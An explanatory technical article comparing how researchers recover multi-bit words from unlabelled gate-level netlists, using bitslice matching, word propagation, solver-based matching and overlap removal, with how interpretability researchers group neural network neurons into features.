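# Recovering words from gate-level circuits, compared with grouping neurons into features

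## Netlists, words, neurons and features

Digital chips compute with single bits, but their designers mostly think in larger units. They write a circuit's source code at the register-transfer level (RTL) in a language such as Verilog, where one line can add two 32-bit numbers. Each of those numbers is a word, an ordered set of wires or one-bit storage elements that the designer treated as one multi-bit value. A synthesis tool then translates the RTL into an optimized gate-level netlist, which lists logic gates, flip-flops and the wires between them. A gate computes a simple function of a few bits, such as AND or NOT. A flip-flop stores one bit, and the flip-flops that store one word form a register. The netlists that reverse engineers work on have no names and don't show which wires made up a word, so a good part of netlist reverse engineering consists of recovering those groups.

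Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its outputs, have a task that looks similar. A trained network also comes as a very large number of small unlabeled elements, its neurons, and these researchers try to group them into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents and uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the network's parameters correspond to the program binary and a neuron, or a combination of neurons, corresponds to a variable. A netlist is also a compiled object, and hardware researchers have spent about two decades on algorithms for grouping its signals into words.

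### One line of RTL

The line `w = c ? v : u` sets w to v if c is 1 and to u if c is 0, where u, v and w are 4-bit words and c is a single bit. Engineers call a circuit that does this a selector or multiplexer. The bit c is a control signal, a wire that controls all bits of a word at once.

The manual for Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, documents the stages in between. As YosysHQ's *Internal cell library* describes, Yosys first turns the question-mark expression into one multiplexer cell with two data inputs, a one-bit select input and a stated width, here 4 bits. All the information about the word is still present at this stage. According to YosysHQ's *The RTL Intermediate Language (RTLIL)*, a wire in Yosys's internal format has a name, a width, a bit order and a lowest valid bit index.

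A later step replaces the 4-bit cell with four one-bit multiplexers. Each is a bitslice, a small one-output function that the tool repeats once per bit to build a multi-bit operation. For bit i the function is

w_i = (c AND v_i) OR (NOT c AND u_i).

Finally the tool maps these functions onto the gates that a particular factory can make. Suppose those are inverters (NOT) and NAND gates, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each bitslice then needs three NAND gates, and all four can share one inverter, which makes 13 gates. Without names, and in arbitrary order, the netlist could look like this:

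```
n10 = NOT(n5)          n17 = NAND(n16, n12)
n11 = NAND(n5, n8)     n18 = NAND(n10, n9)
n12 = NAND(n10, n2)    n19 = NAND(n10, n7)
n13 = NAND(n5, n3)     n20 = NAND(n13, n19)
n14 = NAND(n10, n4)    n21 = NAND(n5, n6)
n15 = NAND(n11, n14)   n22 = NAND(n21, n18)
n16 = NAND(n5, n1)
```

Wires n1 to n9 are inputs. Someone who knows the source can work out that n5 is c, that n10 is its inverse, and that the four bits of w, from lowest to highest, are n20, n15, n22 and n17. Without the source, they have to start from the wiring. A common first step is to trace backwards from a wire, often only to a limited depth, to find its fan-in cone, which is the set of all gates and inputs that can affect it. The cone of n15 contains the gates n10, n11 and n14 and the inputs n4, n5 and n8. The cone of n17 has the same shape but shares only n5 and n10 with the cone of n15.

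If the design also stored w in a register, the register would be split into bits too. Yosys has flip-flop cells of any width at the word level but only one-bit flip-flops at the gate level, so one 4-bit register would become four entries in the list, all with the same clock wire.

### What the netlist keeps

A netlist preserves the circuit's function exactly. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that recovers RTL from netlists, states the condition as f_R(x) = f_O(x) for every input x, where f_O is the function of the original circuit and f_R that of the recovered code. The selector has nine input bits, so there are only 512 cases and all of them can be tried. The netlist also contains all the wiring. *Highway to HAL* (2019), which introduced an open-source framework for analyzing netlists, describes the netlist as a graph with gates as nodes and connections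 as edges, so general graph algorithms apply to it.

In *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) list what the analyst lacks: descriptive information such as names and comments, the boundaries of modules (the blocks, such as an adder or a memory controller, from which a designer assembles a chip), and the hierarchy of modules within modules. The synthesis tool causes only part of this loss. Yosys, one such tool, tries to keep names that a user supplied, and when it flattens a design, dissolving the modules into one level, it can attach the old names to the renamed objects. The names disappear mainly because of how the analyst obtains the netlist. The analyst may etch a chip away layer by layer and photograph the transistors and metal tracks, which have no labels, or decode the configuration file of an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can program after manufacture.

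Word boundaries and bit order are lost in a more basic way, because the 13 gates above contain no information about either. Two separate 2-bit selectors or four unrelated one-bit selectors, sharing the same select line, would produce the same list of gates. The four bitslices are interchangeable, so all 24 orders of the bits of w fit the gates equally well. The missing information could only come from the surrounding logic. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, describe a tool that finds multi-bit registers and small memories but cannot in general determine the order of their bits. They recovered the order for some registers by starting from adders and subtractors, where carries fix it, and following those ordered words through the gates to the register.

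Real netlists are also much less tidy than the example. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) notes that the optimizer may merge a word's logic with unrelated logic nearby. FPGAs build their logic from lookup tables, small memories that can hold any function of a few inputs, and *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information* (2023) reports that one table can absorb so much logic that the structure nearly vanishes. Netlists can also contain many redundant elements. When Subramanyan and colleagues removed buffers, delays, paired inverters and other redundant elements from a large commercial-style chip design, the number of combinational elements (gates, as opposed to storage) fell from 375,090 to 168,730.

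Tang and colleagues note that one function can have several equivalent RTL forms, such as an algebraic expression, a sum of products or a case statement. Proving that recovered code matches the netlist therefore shows that the code gives the right outputs, but not that it uses the same words as the designer's code.

The hardware literature calls for some caution. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that almost all netlist algorithms assume an error-free netlist, which imaging a real chip does not produce. Only 31 of the papers reported public tools or data, and the surveyors could reproduce the key results of seven.

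### Neurons, directions and features

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x and computes

h = σ(Wx + b).

Training sets the table of weights W and the list of offsets b. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. The result h is the layer's activation vector, and each coordinate h_i is a neuron. A large language model has thousands of neurons in each of many layers. Anyone who has the weights can compute the network's output for any input, so here too the function and the wiring are fully available. But the neurons never came from source code with named variables.

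It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one feature. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, opens with a well-known description of that ideal, in which one neuron of an image classifier is active only for the color red and another only for a dog's snout. In real networks many neurons are active on several kinds of input that seem to have nothing in common, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Many researchers have therefore moved from neurons to directions. A direction is a vector d in the same space as h, and the amount of it in a given activation is

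d · h = d_1h_1 + d_2h_2 + … + d_nh_n.

A single neuron is the direction in which one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0, whereas a typical direction mixes many neurons. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that are not orthogonal. Each feature then draws on many neurons, which it shares with many other features.

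Researchers disagree about how badly single neurons serve as units. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's MLP neurons, which have the form given above, are as sparse a basis as these dictionaries. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a standard subject-verb agreement test. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also works with neurons directly. It draws on Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that generalize across related patterns. If so, some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things would have a single, less obvious meaning.

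Neurons still need to be grouped even if Arora and colleagues are right. Finding that a few neurons control one task does not prove that each of them has a single meaning, and in another of their tests the explanation relied on sets of neurons. The model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering a set's activity.

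The word "feature" has no settled definition. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls it "a central yet elusive concept". Traditionally, a feature is a characteristic of the input data. A broader definition includes any measurable property, even one for which people have no concept. Here, a feature is a property that the network represents and uses. This excludes information that an observer could read from the activations but that doesn't affect the output.

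Hardware researchers can check a word-recovery algorithm for mistakes by synthesizing an open-source design, running the algorithm on the netlist and comparing the recovered words with those in the RTL. Subramanyan and colleagues obtained several of their test circuits by synthesizing open-source designs. For a network that learned its weights from data, researchers usually have no known set of correct features to compare against.

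### What the groups are for

Making a chip involves many companies in many countries, any of which might add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit. Subramanyan and colleagues planted two in known designs to see what their algorithms would find. The first was in a voting machine. After someone pressed a secret sequence of seven keys, it gave every later vote to one chosen candidate. Ordinary testing could easily miss this Trojan, but the algorithms recovered a new multiplexer that chose between the number of the button the voter had pressed and the contents of a register, in a design with very few multiplexers or registers. The second Trojan, in a small processor, set certain results to zero once the chip had executed five XOR instructions in a row, and the algorithms found the counter that tracked them. Subramanyan and colleagues think an analyst would very likely have noticed the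 first Trojan. But they knew where to look, and no analyst searched without that knowledge, so the experiment is better evidence that grouping makes a Trojan visible than that people will catch it. The same methods also help people copy designs, and Fyrbiak and colleagues cite an estimate that reverse engineering costs chip companies several billion dollars a year. Interpretability researchers want groups for a related reason. A model's answers on test inputs do not show how it reached them or what it would do on other inputs, and a list of thousands of activations is no easier to read than a list of gates. If researchers find a set of neurons that stands for "the state this city is in", they can check whether the model worked out the state on the way to its answer, and can intervene on that step.

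### Membership, order and meaning

The aggregation problem is deciding which low-level elements belong together, in what order, and what value or operation the group stands for.

Membership in the example means identifying n15, n17, n20 and n22 as the bits of one word and excluding the other nine gate outputs. Karadağ and colleagues describe two main cues, which are that bits of one word usually have similar logic around them and usually share control signals. In a neural network, membership means deciding which neurons or directions together carry one feature.

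Order fixes how the bits add up to a number. The value of the word is

w = 1·w_0 + 2·w_1 + 4·w_2 + 8·w_3,

so an analyst who exchanges the first and last bits will read 1 as 8. For the selector this does no harm, since it treats all its bits alike. An adder is different, because carries run from the low bits to the high ones. Most groups of neurons have nothing like bit positions. What they have is a coefficient for each neuron, and the formula for the word has the same form as the formula for a direction, except that the coefficients must be 1, 2, 4 and 8, each used once. Finding the order of a word is thus a restricted version of finding the weights of a direction. Some groups of neurons may also have an arrangement of their own. If the members stand for successive values of a quantity that wraps around, like the hour on a clock, each of them has a place on the circle.

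After the bits of a word are grouped and ordered, the remaining step is to work out what the word means. Tang and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Their system uses a language model to operate circuit-analysis tools, and its candidate RTL for one circuit kept failing the equivalence check. The system then tested specific values for the sum of two of the inputs. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512. The circuit was treating the sum as a signed 10-bit number, which has a maximum of 511, and the candidate passed once this was corrected. The system recovered provably equivalent RTL for all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest, though these circuits had no storage and their input and output widths were given.

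A proof of this kind shows what operation a circuit performs, but not what a word represents, such as the number of a voter's button. Karadağ and colleagues treat finding what words represent as a separate last stage, for which the only published method so far is manual analysis by experts. Meaning in a neural network is mostly a matter of what a group of neurons represents. A researcher proposes a description, such as "the input mentions a city in Texas", and tests whether it predicts when the group is active and whether changing the group's activity changes the output as expected. A description can hold for most inputs and fail for some, and it is often unclear how many failures should count against it.

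### Partitions, covers and changes of basis

Methods also differ in the kind of grouping they allow. In a partition, every element belongs to exactly one group. This is the natural assumption when grouping flip-flops into registers, since a designer normally declares each stored bit as part of one register.

In a cover, every element belongs to at least one group and may belong to several. The gates of the selector, sorted by bitslice, already form a cover, because the inverter n10 belongs to all four bitslices. Words can overlap even in the source code, where a designer may take eight bits of a longer word and use them as a separate word. The algorithms of Subramanyan and colleagues also produce overlapping candidates, tens of thousands on the larger designs. A final step keeps a subset in which no gate appears twice, chosen to include as many gates as possible. The result is a partition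 of only part of the circuit, since even before this step the candidates included only 45% to 93% of the gates in the test designs. Subramanyan and colleagues report that the step reduces coverage only slightly. When they looked for Trojans, however, they also examined the candidates from before this step, because it can discard a component that would have revealed the Trojan.

A change of basis groups neurons into weighted mixtures. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations h_1 and h_2, and the network represents one feature by the sum h_1 + h_2 and another by the difference h_1 − h_2. If the activations are 3 and 1, the features have the values 4 and 2. Both groups contain the same two neurons and differ only in the signs of their coefficients, so no partition or cover could describe them. A change of basis in the strict sense has as many directions as neurons and loses no information.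 In this example, the activations can be recovered from the feature values as (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1. The dictionaries of sparse autoencoders also build groups as weighted mixtures, but they usually contain many more directions than there are neurons, so they are not strictly bases.

The kind of grouping chosen affects the size of the search. Four elements have 15 partitions, 32,297 covers and infinitely many changes of basis. Ten elements already have 115,975 partitions. An algorithm cannot try every grouping in a circuit with thousands of gates, so it needs some cue that suggests likely groups. In a datapath, the part of a chip that moves and transforms words, an obvious cue is the same small function repeated many times.

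## Repeated bitslices and word propagation

Synthesis usually produces one copy of a small function for each bit of a datapath operation, as it produced four one-bit multiplexers for the 4-bit selector. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, March 2013) used these repetitions to find multi-bit components in a netlist. Three months later, *WordRev* (Li, Gascón and colleagues, 2013) presented a method for deriving word-level structures. Users can also specify a sequence of word operations, and the tool extracts the gates that perform them. Pramod Subramanyan and Sharad Malik worked on both papers, and the longer paper with the Trojan experiments combines the tools from both. It reuses WordRev's word propagation and module matching, and adds a test for decoders and an integer program that removes overlaps.

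They assume that the analyst has the netlist and knows what a datasheet would say about the chip's function and pins, but has no source code. They concentrate on the datapath because its regularity suits algorithms and because it contains most of the gates in a processor-like chip. They also expect a Trojan that waits for a rare sequence of inputs to need counters, decoders and multiplexers, which their tools can find. Most of the algorithms search the wiring for a candidate group of gates, then test the group's function to accept or reject it.

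### Cuts and matching functions

Nothing in a netlist marks where a bitslice begins, so the tool tries many starting points. A cut of a wire is a set of wires in its fan-in cone whose values together determine the value of that wire. The tool computes the cuts of a gate's output from the cuts of its inputs. It takes one cut of each input, forms the union, and keeps the result if it has at most six wires. Every wire also counts as a cut of itself. For n15, one of the four outputs of the selector, this procedure gives seven cuts:

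```
n10:  {n10}  {n5}
n11:  {n11}  {n5, n8}
n14:  {n14}  {n10, n4}  {n5, n4}
n15:  {n15}  {n11, n14}  {n11, n10, n4}  {n11, n5, n4}
      {n5, n8, n14}  {n5, n8, n10, n4}  {n5, n8, n4}
```

The function of n15 depends on the cut. In terms of n11 and n14, it is a NAND. In terms of n5, n8 and n4, it is (n5 AND n8) OR (NOT n5 AND n4), which is the multiplexer. The tool keeps every cut because there is no way to know in advance which one corresponds to something the designer repeated. With cuts limited to six inputs, Subramanyan and colleagues found an average of 15 to 35 per gate, or several hundred thousand for their largest ordinary test design, a floating-point unit with 14,291 gates. The number rises steeply if larger cuts are allowed. They consider the limit a minor restriction, since most common bitslices have fewer than six inputs (one bit of an adder has three).

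Next the tool sorts the cuts into classes by function, ignoring the order of the inputs. For example, ab + c and bc + a, where ab means a AND b and + means OR, belong to the same class because they differ only in how the wires are named. Six inputs have 720 possible orders, which is manageable, but Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* that the number of orders becomes a serious obstacle for circuits with tens or hundreds of inputs. This is one reason to begin with small pieces.

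Azriel and colleagues contrast this approach with structural matching, which searches for a fixed arrangement of gates and fails if the arrangement differs even slightly. Synthesis tools can build the same function from different gates. If one of the four multiplexers consisted of AND and OR gates instead of NANDs, it would still fall in the same class as the other three because it computes the same function.

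Repetition alone does not identify a word, however. The two-input NAND is the most frequent function in the selector's netlist, occurring twelve times, but those twelve gates are not a 12-bit word. The tool therefore compares each class with a library of known datapath functions, such as the multiplexer and the carry function of an adder. It also needs evidence from the wiring that particular copies belong together.

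### Joining bitslices

One kind of evidence is a shared signal. The tool takes all the bitslices that match the multiplexer function and groups those with the same select wire. In the example, n15, n17, n20 and n22 all have n5 as their select, so they become one 4-bit multiplexer. Of their remaining inputs, n8, n1, n3 and n6 pass through when n5 is 1, so they are the bits of v, and n4, n2, n7 and n9 are the bits of u. The tool started with thirteen unlabeled gates and has now identified which wires belong to each of the three words, but not the order of their bits.

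The algorithm greedily puts every matching bitslice with the same select wire into one group. It would therefore merge two separate 2-bit selectors that share a select wire, and no functional test could reveal the error.

In an adder, the bitslices form a chain. The carry out of bit i is

c_{i+1} = a_i b_i + b_i c_i + c_i a_i,

and it is an input of the next bitslice. The tool looks for matching bitslices in which the output of one feeds another. The same search finds parity trees, which compute whether a word contains an odd number of ones. In the floating-point unit, Subramanyan and colleagues found 140 multiplexers and 59 decoders from shared signals, and 37 adders or subtractors and 10 parity trees from propagated ones.

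The tool can also group bitslices whose function is not in the library if they share a signal. An analyst then has a candidate module of a few dozen or a few hundred gates to study, for instance by simulating it with random inputs. The tool later joins neighboring modules of compatible types. For example, it can combine small multiplexers into a larger one or attach a decoder to the multiplexers it controls.

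Some word operations have neither a shared signal nor a chain. In a bitwise AND of two words, bit i of the result depends only on bit i of each operand, and no wire connects one bit to the next. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*, which adapts these methods to FPGAs, notes that the function of the bitslices cannot identify such a word. Its tool also uses a separate analysis that groups the flip-flops before and after the operation. With this addition, the tool found 20 bitwise operations in an encryption core that had no carry chains, but it assigned only 39% of that design's elements to modules.

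### Following words through the circuit

The inputs and outputs of a recovered multiplexer or adder are wires that the circuit operates on together, so the tool records them as initial words. The same values often continue through other gates, where no library function would identify them, so word propagation follows them there. The first version, from March 2013, compared only the structure of the gates. If the bits of a word went into structurally identical gates, the outputs of those gates became a new word. In the floating-point unit, 758 initial words produced 2,461 more this way. Subramanyan and colleagues later replaced this version with the one from WordRev, which also checks whether the word's value gets through the gates, and report that it works better.

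The newer version guesses a target word and then checks it. Take a selector that inverts its output:

w_i = NOT(c ? v_i : u_i).

Suppose the tool has already identified u_1, u_2 and u_3 as a word, and each w_i is the output of a single gate, an inverting multiplexer. The bits of u enter three gates of the same type at the same port, so the tool treats w_1, w_2 and w_3 as a candidate word. To look for control signals, it traces back a few gates from each output and keeps the wires shared by all three fan-in cones. In this example, the only shared wire is c.

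To check the guess, the tool simulates this part of the circuit with five values instead of two. Besides 0 and 1 there is D, which stands for a bit that could be either, not-D, which is its inverse, and X, which means unknown. The rules follow from ordinary logic:

```
AND(D, 1) = D      AND(D, 0) = 0      AND(0, X) = 0
NOT(D) = not-D     NOT(X) = X
```

An AND gate with a 0 at one input always outputs 0, so an unknown value at the other input does no harm. The tool sets every bit of u to D and every bit of v to X, and tries different values of c:

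| c | c AND v_i | NOT c AND u_i | w_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | D | not-D |
| 1 | X | 0 | X |
| X | X | X | X |

With c at 0, all three outputs are not-D. This proves that w is the inverse of u whenever c is 0, whatever the value of v, so the tool accepts w as a word. If c is 1 or unknown, the outputs are X and the check fails. If the tool started from v instead, the check would succeed with c at 1. The tool can also work backwards. It picks a candidate word from the wires that lead to a known word and tests whether the candidate propagates forward. Each word that passes can start another round.

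One simulation covers all possible values of a word, which for 32 bits is more than four billion. The number of simulations depends on the control signals. The tool takes these three at a time and tries all eight combinations of values, with every other input at X. Ten control wires have 120 such triples and so need 960 short simulations. The search may miss a word that can pass only when four control wires all have the right values, unless some wire further along already combines them.

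Using X also loses some information. If the same word feeds both data inputs of the selector, the output is the inverse of that word whether c is 0 or 1, but the rules give X when c is X. This kind of error makes the tool miss words but does not create false ones.

False words can arise in other ways. According to the published description, every bit of the starting word u receives the same symbol D, so the simulation does not track where each bit goes. Under the usual rules, AND(D, D) is D, so three AND gates that each combine two different bits of u would apparently pass, even though none of their outputs copies a bit of u. The check also does not test whether u was a word in the first place. Three unrelated wires that run through inverting multiplexers with the same select signal would also pass, and the tool would then carry the false word into the next part of the circuit. A single success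 is therefore weak evidence that a group of bits is a real word, but the group is more likely to be one if its bits pass many stages together under several different control signals.

### Matching the circuit between two words

Bitslice matching cannot handle functions with more than six inputs, or components that lack a simple wiring pattern. Known words offer another way to find components, because a circuit between words probably performs some operation on them. Given two input words w_1 and w_2 and an output word w, the tool cuts out the largest piece of logic C that connects them. C often has other inputs, which Subramanyan and colleagues call side inputs. These inputs may determine, for example, whether the circuit adds or subtracts.

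The tool then compares C with reference circuits for common operations. If X stands for all values of the input words, Y for the side inputs and R for a reference circuit, the condition is

there is a Y such that for every X, C(X, Y) = R(X).

Programs called QBF solvers can decide statements of this form. The inverting selector has input words u and v and side input c. For the reference operation "invert u", the solver finds that the circuit performs this operation when c = 0.

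In this way the tool recognized an 8-bit arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that performs calculations, in a version of the 8051 microcontroller. The unit adds, subtracts, rotates or negates depending on the side inputs, so bitslice matching alone could not have found it. But the researchers had first read the chip's instruction set to learn which operations to expect and how wide the inputs were. They acknowledge that a fully general detector would be hard to write because the operations differ between designs.

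The method also depends on starting with the right words. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* applies the same kind of solver to FPGA designs. In two processors, the region between the registers did not have the expected shape, so automatic detection worked less well. When the researchers supplied the correct boundary, the solver identified the unit's functions. Karadağ and colleagues make a related criticism in their survey, citing the work of Subramanyan and colleagues as an example of module identification that assumes a perfect division of the netlist into modules.

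### Decoders and counters

A decoder takes a binary number and sets the output with that number to 1. With inputs a and b, its four outputs are

NOT a AND NOT b,  a AND NOT b,  NOT a AND b,  a AND b.

The outputs all depend on the same inputs, though they need not look like copies of one function and do not form a word in the usual sense. The set of inputs a wire depends on is its support. In an adder the supports differ, because the lowest output bit depends only on the lowest bits of the operands, and each higher output bit depends on more of the operand bits.

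The common-support test traces each wire back through the gates to the chip's inputs and the outputs of flip-flops, and puts two wires in the same class if they reach the same set. This gives the outputs of a possible decoder but not its inputs, because the traced region may also include earlier logic that computes those inputs. The tool separates the two parts by intersecting the fan-in cones of all the outputs, where an output's fan-in cone is the set of gates that feed into it. Gates in every cone belong to the earlier logic, and the remaining gates form the candidate module.

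The tool then runs a functional test, checking that each output can be 1 for some input and that no two outputs are ever 1 at the same time. Decoders have both properties, but so do other circuits. For example, the pair "a AND b" and "NOT a AND NOT b" passes the test even if it comes from two unrelated lines of source code. Across all its methods, the tool proposed 5,447 decoders in the 8051 microcontroller, a design with 8,164 gates, and only 48 remained after it removed overlaps.

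The search for counters also combines a wiring pattern with a functional test. In a binary counter that counts up, a bit changes when all the lower bits are 1. The flip-flop for that bit must therefore receive signals from all the lower flip-flops and none from the higher ones. The tool searches for ordered sets of flip-flops with this pattern of connections. Because a set could have the right connections without counting, a solver then checks that each bit changes at the right moments and that the conditions for enabling and resetting the count are the same for every bit. Subramanyan and colleagues found five counters in the 8051.

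### Removing overlaps

All these algorithms run independently and often claim the same gates. In the 8051, for example, the logic that reads a small memory consists of multiplexers, so the tool finds it once as a memory and again as many separate multiplexers. In the March 2013 paper, Subramanyan and colleagues deleted any module that lay entirely inside another and left the remaining conflicts to a human analyst. The longer paper treats the choice as an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each candidate module j gets a variable x_j that is 1 if the module stays and 0 if it goes. If S_j is the number of elements in the module, the program maximizes

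S_1 x_1 + S_2 x_2 + … + S_M x_M,

where M is the number of candidates. For every gate or flip-flop that several modules contain, the variables of those modules may add up to at most 1. An alternative version sets a coverage target and minimizes the number of modules, which may give the analyst less to read.

This basic form can only keep or discard whole modules. Suppose a 5-bit multiplexer has three gates per bitslice and one shared inverter, 16 gates in total, and two of its bitslices also belong to a memory with 40 gates. The program would keep the memory and discard the entire multiplexer. It would be better to also keep the three bitslices that do not conflict with the memory.

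Subramanyan and colleagues therefore introduced a "sliceable" form for modules such as multiplexers and decoders, which still make sense with some bits removed. For such a module, each bitslice k has its own variable y_k, and another variable y_0 stands for the parts that the bitslices share, such as the inverter. Two extra conditions tie them together:

y_0 ≥ y_k for every bitslice k,

y_1 + y_2 + … + y_n ≥ 2 y_0.

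The first prevents the program from keeping a bitslice without the inverter it needs. The second requires any module that is kept to have at least two bitslices. In the example, the program can now keep three bitslices with nine gates, the inverter and the whole memory, for a total of 50 gates. On the test designs, slicing raised coverage by 0.5 to 11.8 percentage points. The largest gain was in an on-chip router, where slicing also increased the number of modules from 52 to 98.

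Slicing can repair some groups that the greedy search made too large, but it can also damage correct ones. If the memory in the example were a false match, the program would still select it and cut two bits off a genuine 5-bit word. The objective rewards the number of gates covered, regardless of how strong the evidence for each module is.

### How much the tool recovers

Subramanyan and colleagues measured coverage, the percentage of a design's gates that the tool places in some inferred module, on eight netlists:

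| Design | Gates | Coverage with overlaps | Coverage without overlaps | Modules without overlaps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| On-chip router | 896 | 65% | 64% | 98 |
| Voting machine | 1,360 | 53% | 45% | 78 |
| Open8 processor | 1,807 | 70% | 62% | 118 |
| 8080 processor | 2,258 | 64% | 61% | 181 |
| ae18 processor | 3,466 | 69% | 65% | 171 |
| 16-bit MIPS-like processor | 6,986 | 94% | 93% | 49 |
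| 8051 microcontroller | 8,164 | 79% | 76% | 350 |
| Floating-point unit | 14,291 | 78% | 73% | 497 |

No design took much more than three minutes to process. An analyst of the 8051 would examine 350 modules and the uncovered gates instead of 8,164 gates. Before overlaps were removed, there were 9,392 candidates, more than the number of gates.

They also ran the tool on the large chip design from which they had removed redundant elements. The design is a heavily optimized system-on-chip, a chip that combines a processor with other components such as a display controller. Removing the redundant elements sped up the analysis. It also helped with grouping, because those elements had led the tool to infer many equivalent modules with slightly different boundaries. The tool covered 68% of the 168,730 remaining elements, and the full analysis took a little over two hours.

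This run relied on outside knowledge of the chip's design. The searches for counters and shift registers were too slow on the whole chip, so the researchers first divided it into parts. The datasheet listed seven cores, each with its own reset input, and they assigned each flip-flop to a core according to the reset signal that reached it. Coverage in the individual cores ranged from 62% to 88%. It was highest in the display controller, where one structure of more than 12,000 gates reads out the image. Because the researchers knew the chip had a display controller, they wrote a special algorithm to find this structure, which accounts for roughly a tenth of all the gates covered on the chip. The 68% is therefore a good result for an analyst who knows something about the design, but the general algorithms would cover less on their own.

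### Control logic and coverage

The algorithms do worst on designs with a lot of control logic, such as the voting machine. Control logic determines what the datapath does at each step. It is often a state machine, a set of flip-flops that record the current step together with gates that compute the next one. Each of these flip-flops usually has its own rule. For example, one may change when a user presses a button and another when a count ends. Because the bits don't share a common function, a search for repeated bitslices can't group them into words. In the larger test designs, the datapath makes up more of the circuit, which explains much of their higher coverage.

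Azriel and colleagues warn that counting gates can be a deceptive measure of how much an analyst has recovered. Regular structures are numerous, easy to find and limited to a fairly small set of functions, while control logic probably contains more information in fewer gates. To their knowledge, nobody has found a satisfactory way to measure the information recovered.

The Trojan planted in the voting machine added 56 gates to a design with 1,360, and the one planted in the 8051 added only 25 to 8,164. A tool could therefore cover more than 95% of either modified chip and miss the Trojan completely. In the voting machine, the tool found the added multiplexer and several decoders connected to the trigger, but an analyst would still have had to work out by hand the state machine that recognized the key sequence. Subramanyan and colleagues argue that full coverage is unnecessary because a few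 recovered modules can be enough to make an analyst suspicious. Their argument is reasonable for a Trojan that interferes with words in the datapath, as both of theirs did, but it is less reassuring for one confined to control logic.

Coverage also does not measure whether the groups are correct. For the selector's 13 gates, it is 100% whether the tool reports one 4-bit multiplexer or two 2-bit ones, and at most one of these agrees with the source code. The functional tests establish what a group computes, but not where the designer drew the boundaries. A bitslice that matches the multiplexer function certainly computes that function, and if the solver finds that a module adds two words under certain control values, it does add them. Subramanyan and colleagues could have checked the boundaries for the five netlists that came from open-source designs, but the results they report are coverage,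 module counts and running times.

*Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* goes further by separating the elements assigned to any module from those in a module whose function the tool could identify. These made up 75% and 56% of elements, on average, over 11 designs. In one arithmetic core, the tool assigned every element to a module but could identify the function of modules containing only 48% of them. The tool also writes RTL for what it has found, which the researchers compared with the source code using an equivalence checker. This tests whether the code functions correctly, not whether it groups bits into the right words. For registers, the researchers did check the groups, and 210 of the 219 that the tool proposed from shared clock and control signals were correct. The method can still miss many registers, however. It found none in the encryption core,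 whose 3,968 flip-flops all had the same control signal.

Exact matching can also miss bits of a word, because they do not always have identical functions. The lowest bit of an adder often has no incoming carry, so the synthesis tool reduces its logic to a simpler function of two inputs. A misread gate in a netlist recovered from photographs can also make one bit's function differ from the others. In either case, the matching algorithm may find only 31 bits of a 32-bit word. An analyst might notice the odd width, but the algorithm cannot detect that the missing bit almost matched. Other methods therefore measure how similar two fan-in cones are, without requiring them to be identical.

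## Grouping bits whose fan-in cones look alike

Many methods for recovering words assume that every bit of a word undergoes the same computation. If so, the fan-in cones of the bits should resemble each other, and an algorithm can find words by looking for wires with similar cones. In *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*, Meade, Jin and colleagues (2016) expect the resemblance to continue all the way back to the chip's inputs. Two flip-flops of the same word usually take their values from two bits of an earlier word, under the control of the same signals, and the same is true of the earlier word.

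Synthesis often breaks this resemblance, because the tool simplifies each bit wherever it can, whether or not the results still match.

### Adding a constant

When a circuit adds two words a and k, bit i of the sum is a_i XOR k_i XOR c_i, where c_i is the carry from the bit below. The next carry is 1 if at least two of a_i, k_i and c_i are 1. If k is a constant in the source code, the synthesis tool knows all its bits and can simplify both functions:

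| Bit of the constant | Sum bit | Carry to the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a XOR c | a AND c |
| 1 | NOT (a XOR c) | a OR c |

Take `s = a + 5`, where s and a are 4-bit words. In binary, 5 is 0101, and no carry enters the lowest bit. The four sum bits become

```
s_0 = NOT a_0
s_1 = a_1 XOR a_0
s_2 = NOT (a_2 XOR (a_1 AND a_0))
s_3 = a_3 XOR (a_2 OR (a_1 AND a_0))
```

All four bits belong to the same word and come from the same addition, but they have four different functions, with one, two, three and four inputs. Exact matching would put each bit in its own class.

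The constant causes only part of the difference, since the cones in any adder grow with bit position. In a 32-bit adder with two variable operands, the full cone contains two operand bits for the lowest sum bit and 64 for the highest. An algorithm that traces back only a few gates leaves out most of this growth. If it traces back through three carries, for instance, all the cones look the same except the smaller ones of the lowest few bits. With a constant operand, however, each of those three carries can be an AND or an OR, so a single word can contain up to eight patterns.

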